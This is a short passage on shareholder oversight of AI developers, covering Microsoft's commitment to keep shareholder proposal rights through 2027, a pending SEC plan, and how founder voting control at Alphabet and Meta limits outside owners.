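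Companies could keep the shareholder proposal process voluntarily. Microsoft agreed in September to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). If the SEC completes its plan, a diversified owner worried about an AI developer that has made no such commitment could still request a private meeting or vote against the company's directors, though at Alphabet and Meta the founders would outvote that owner.
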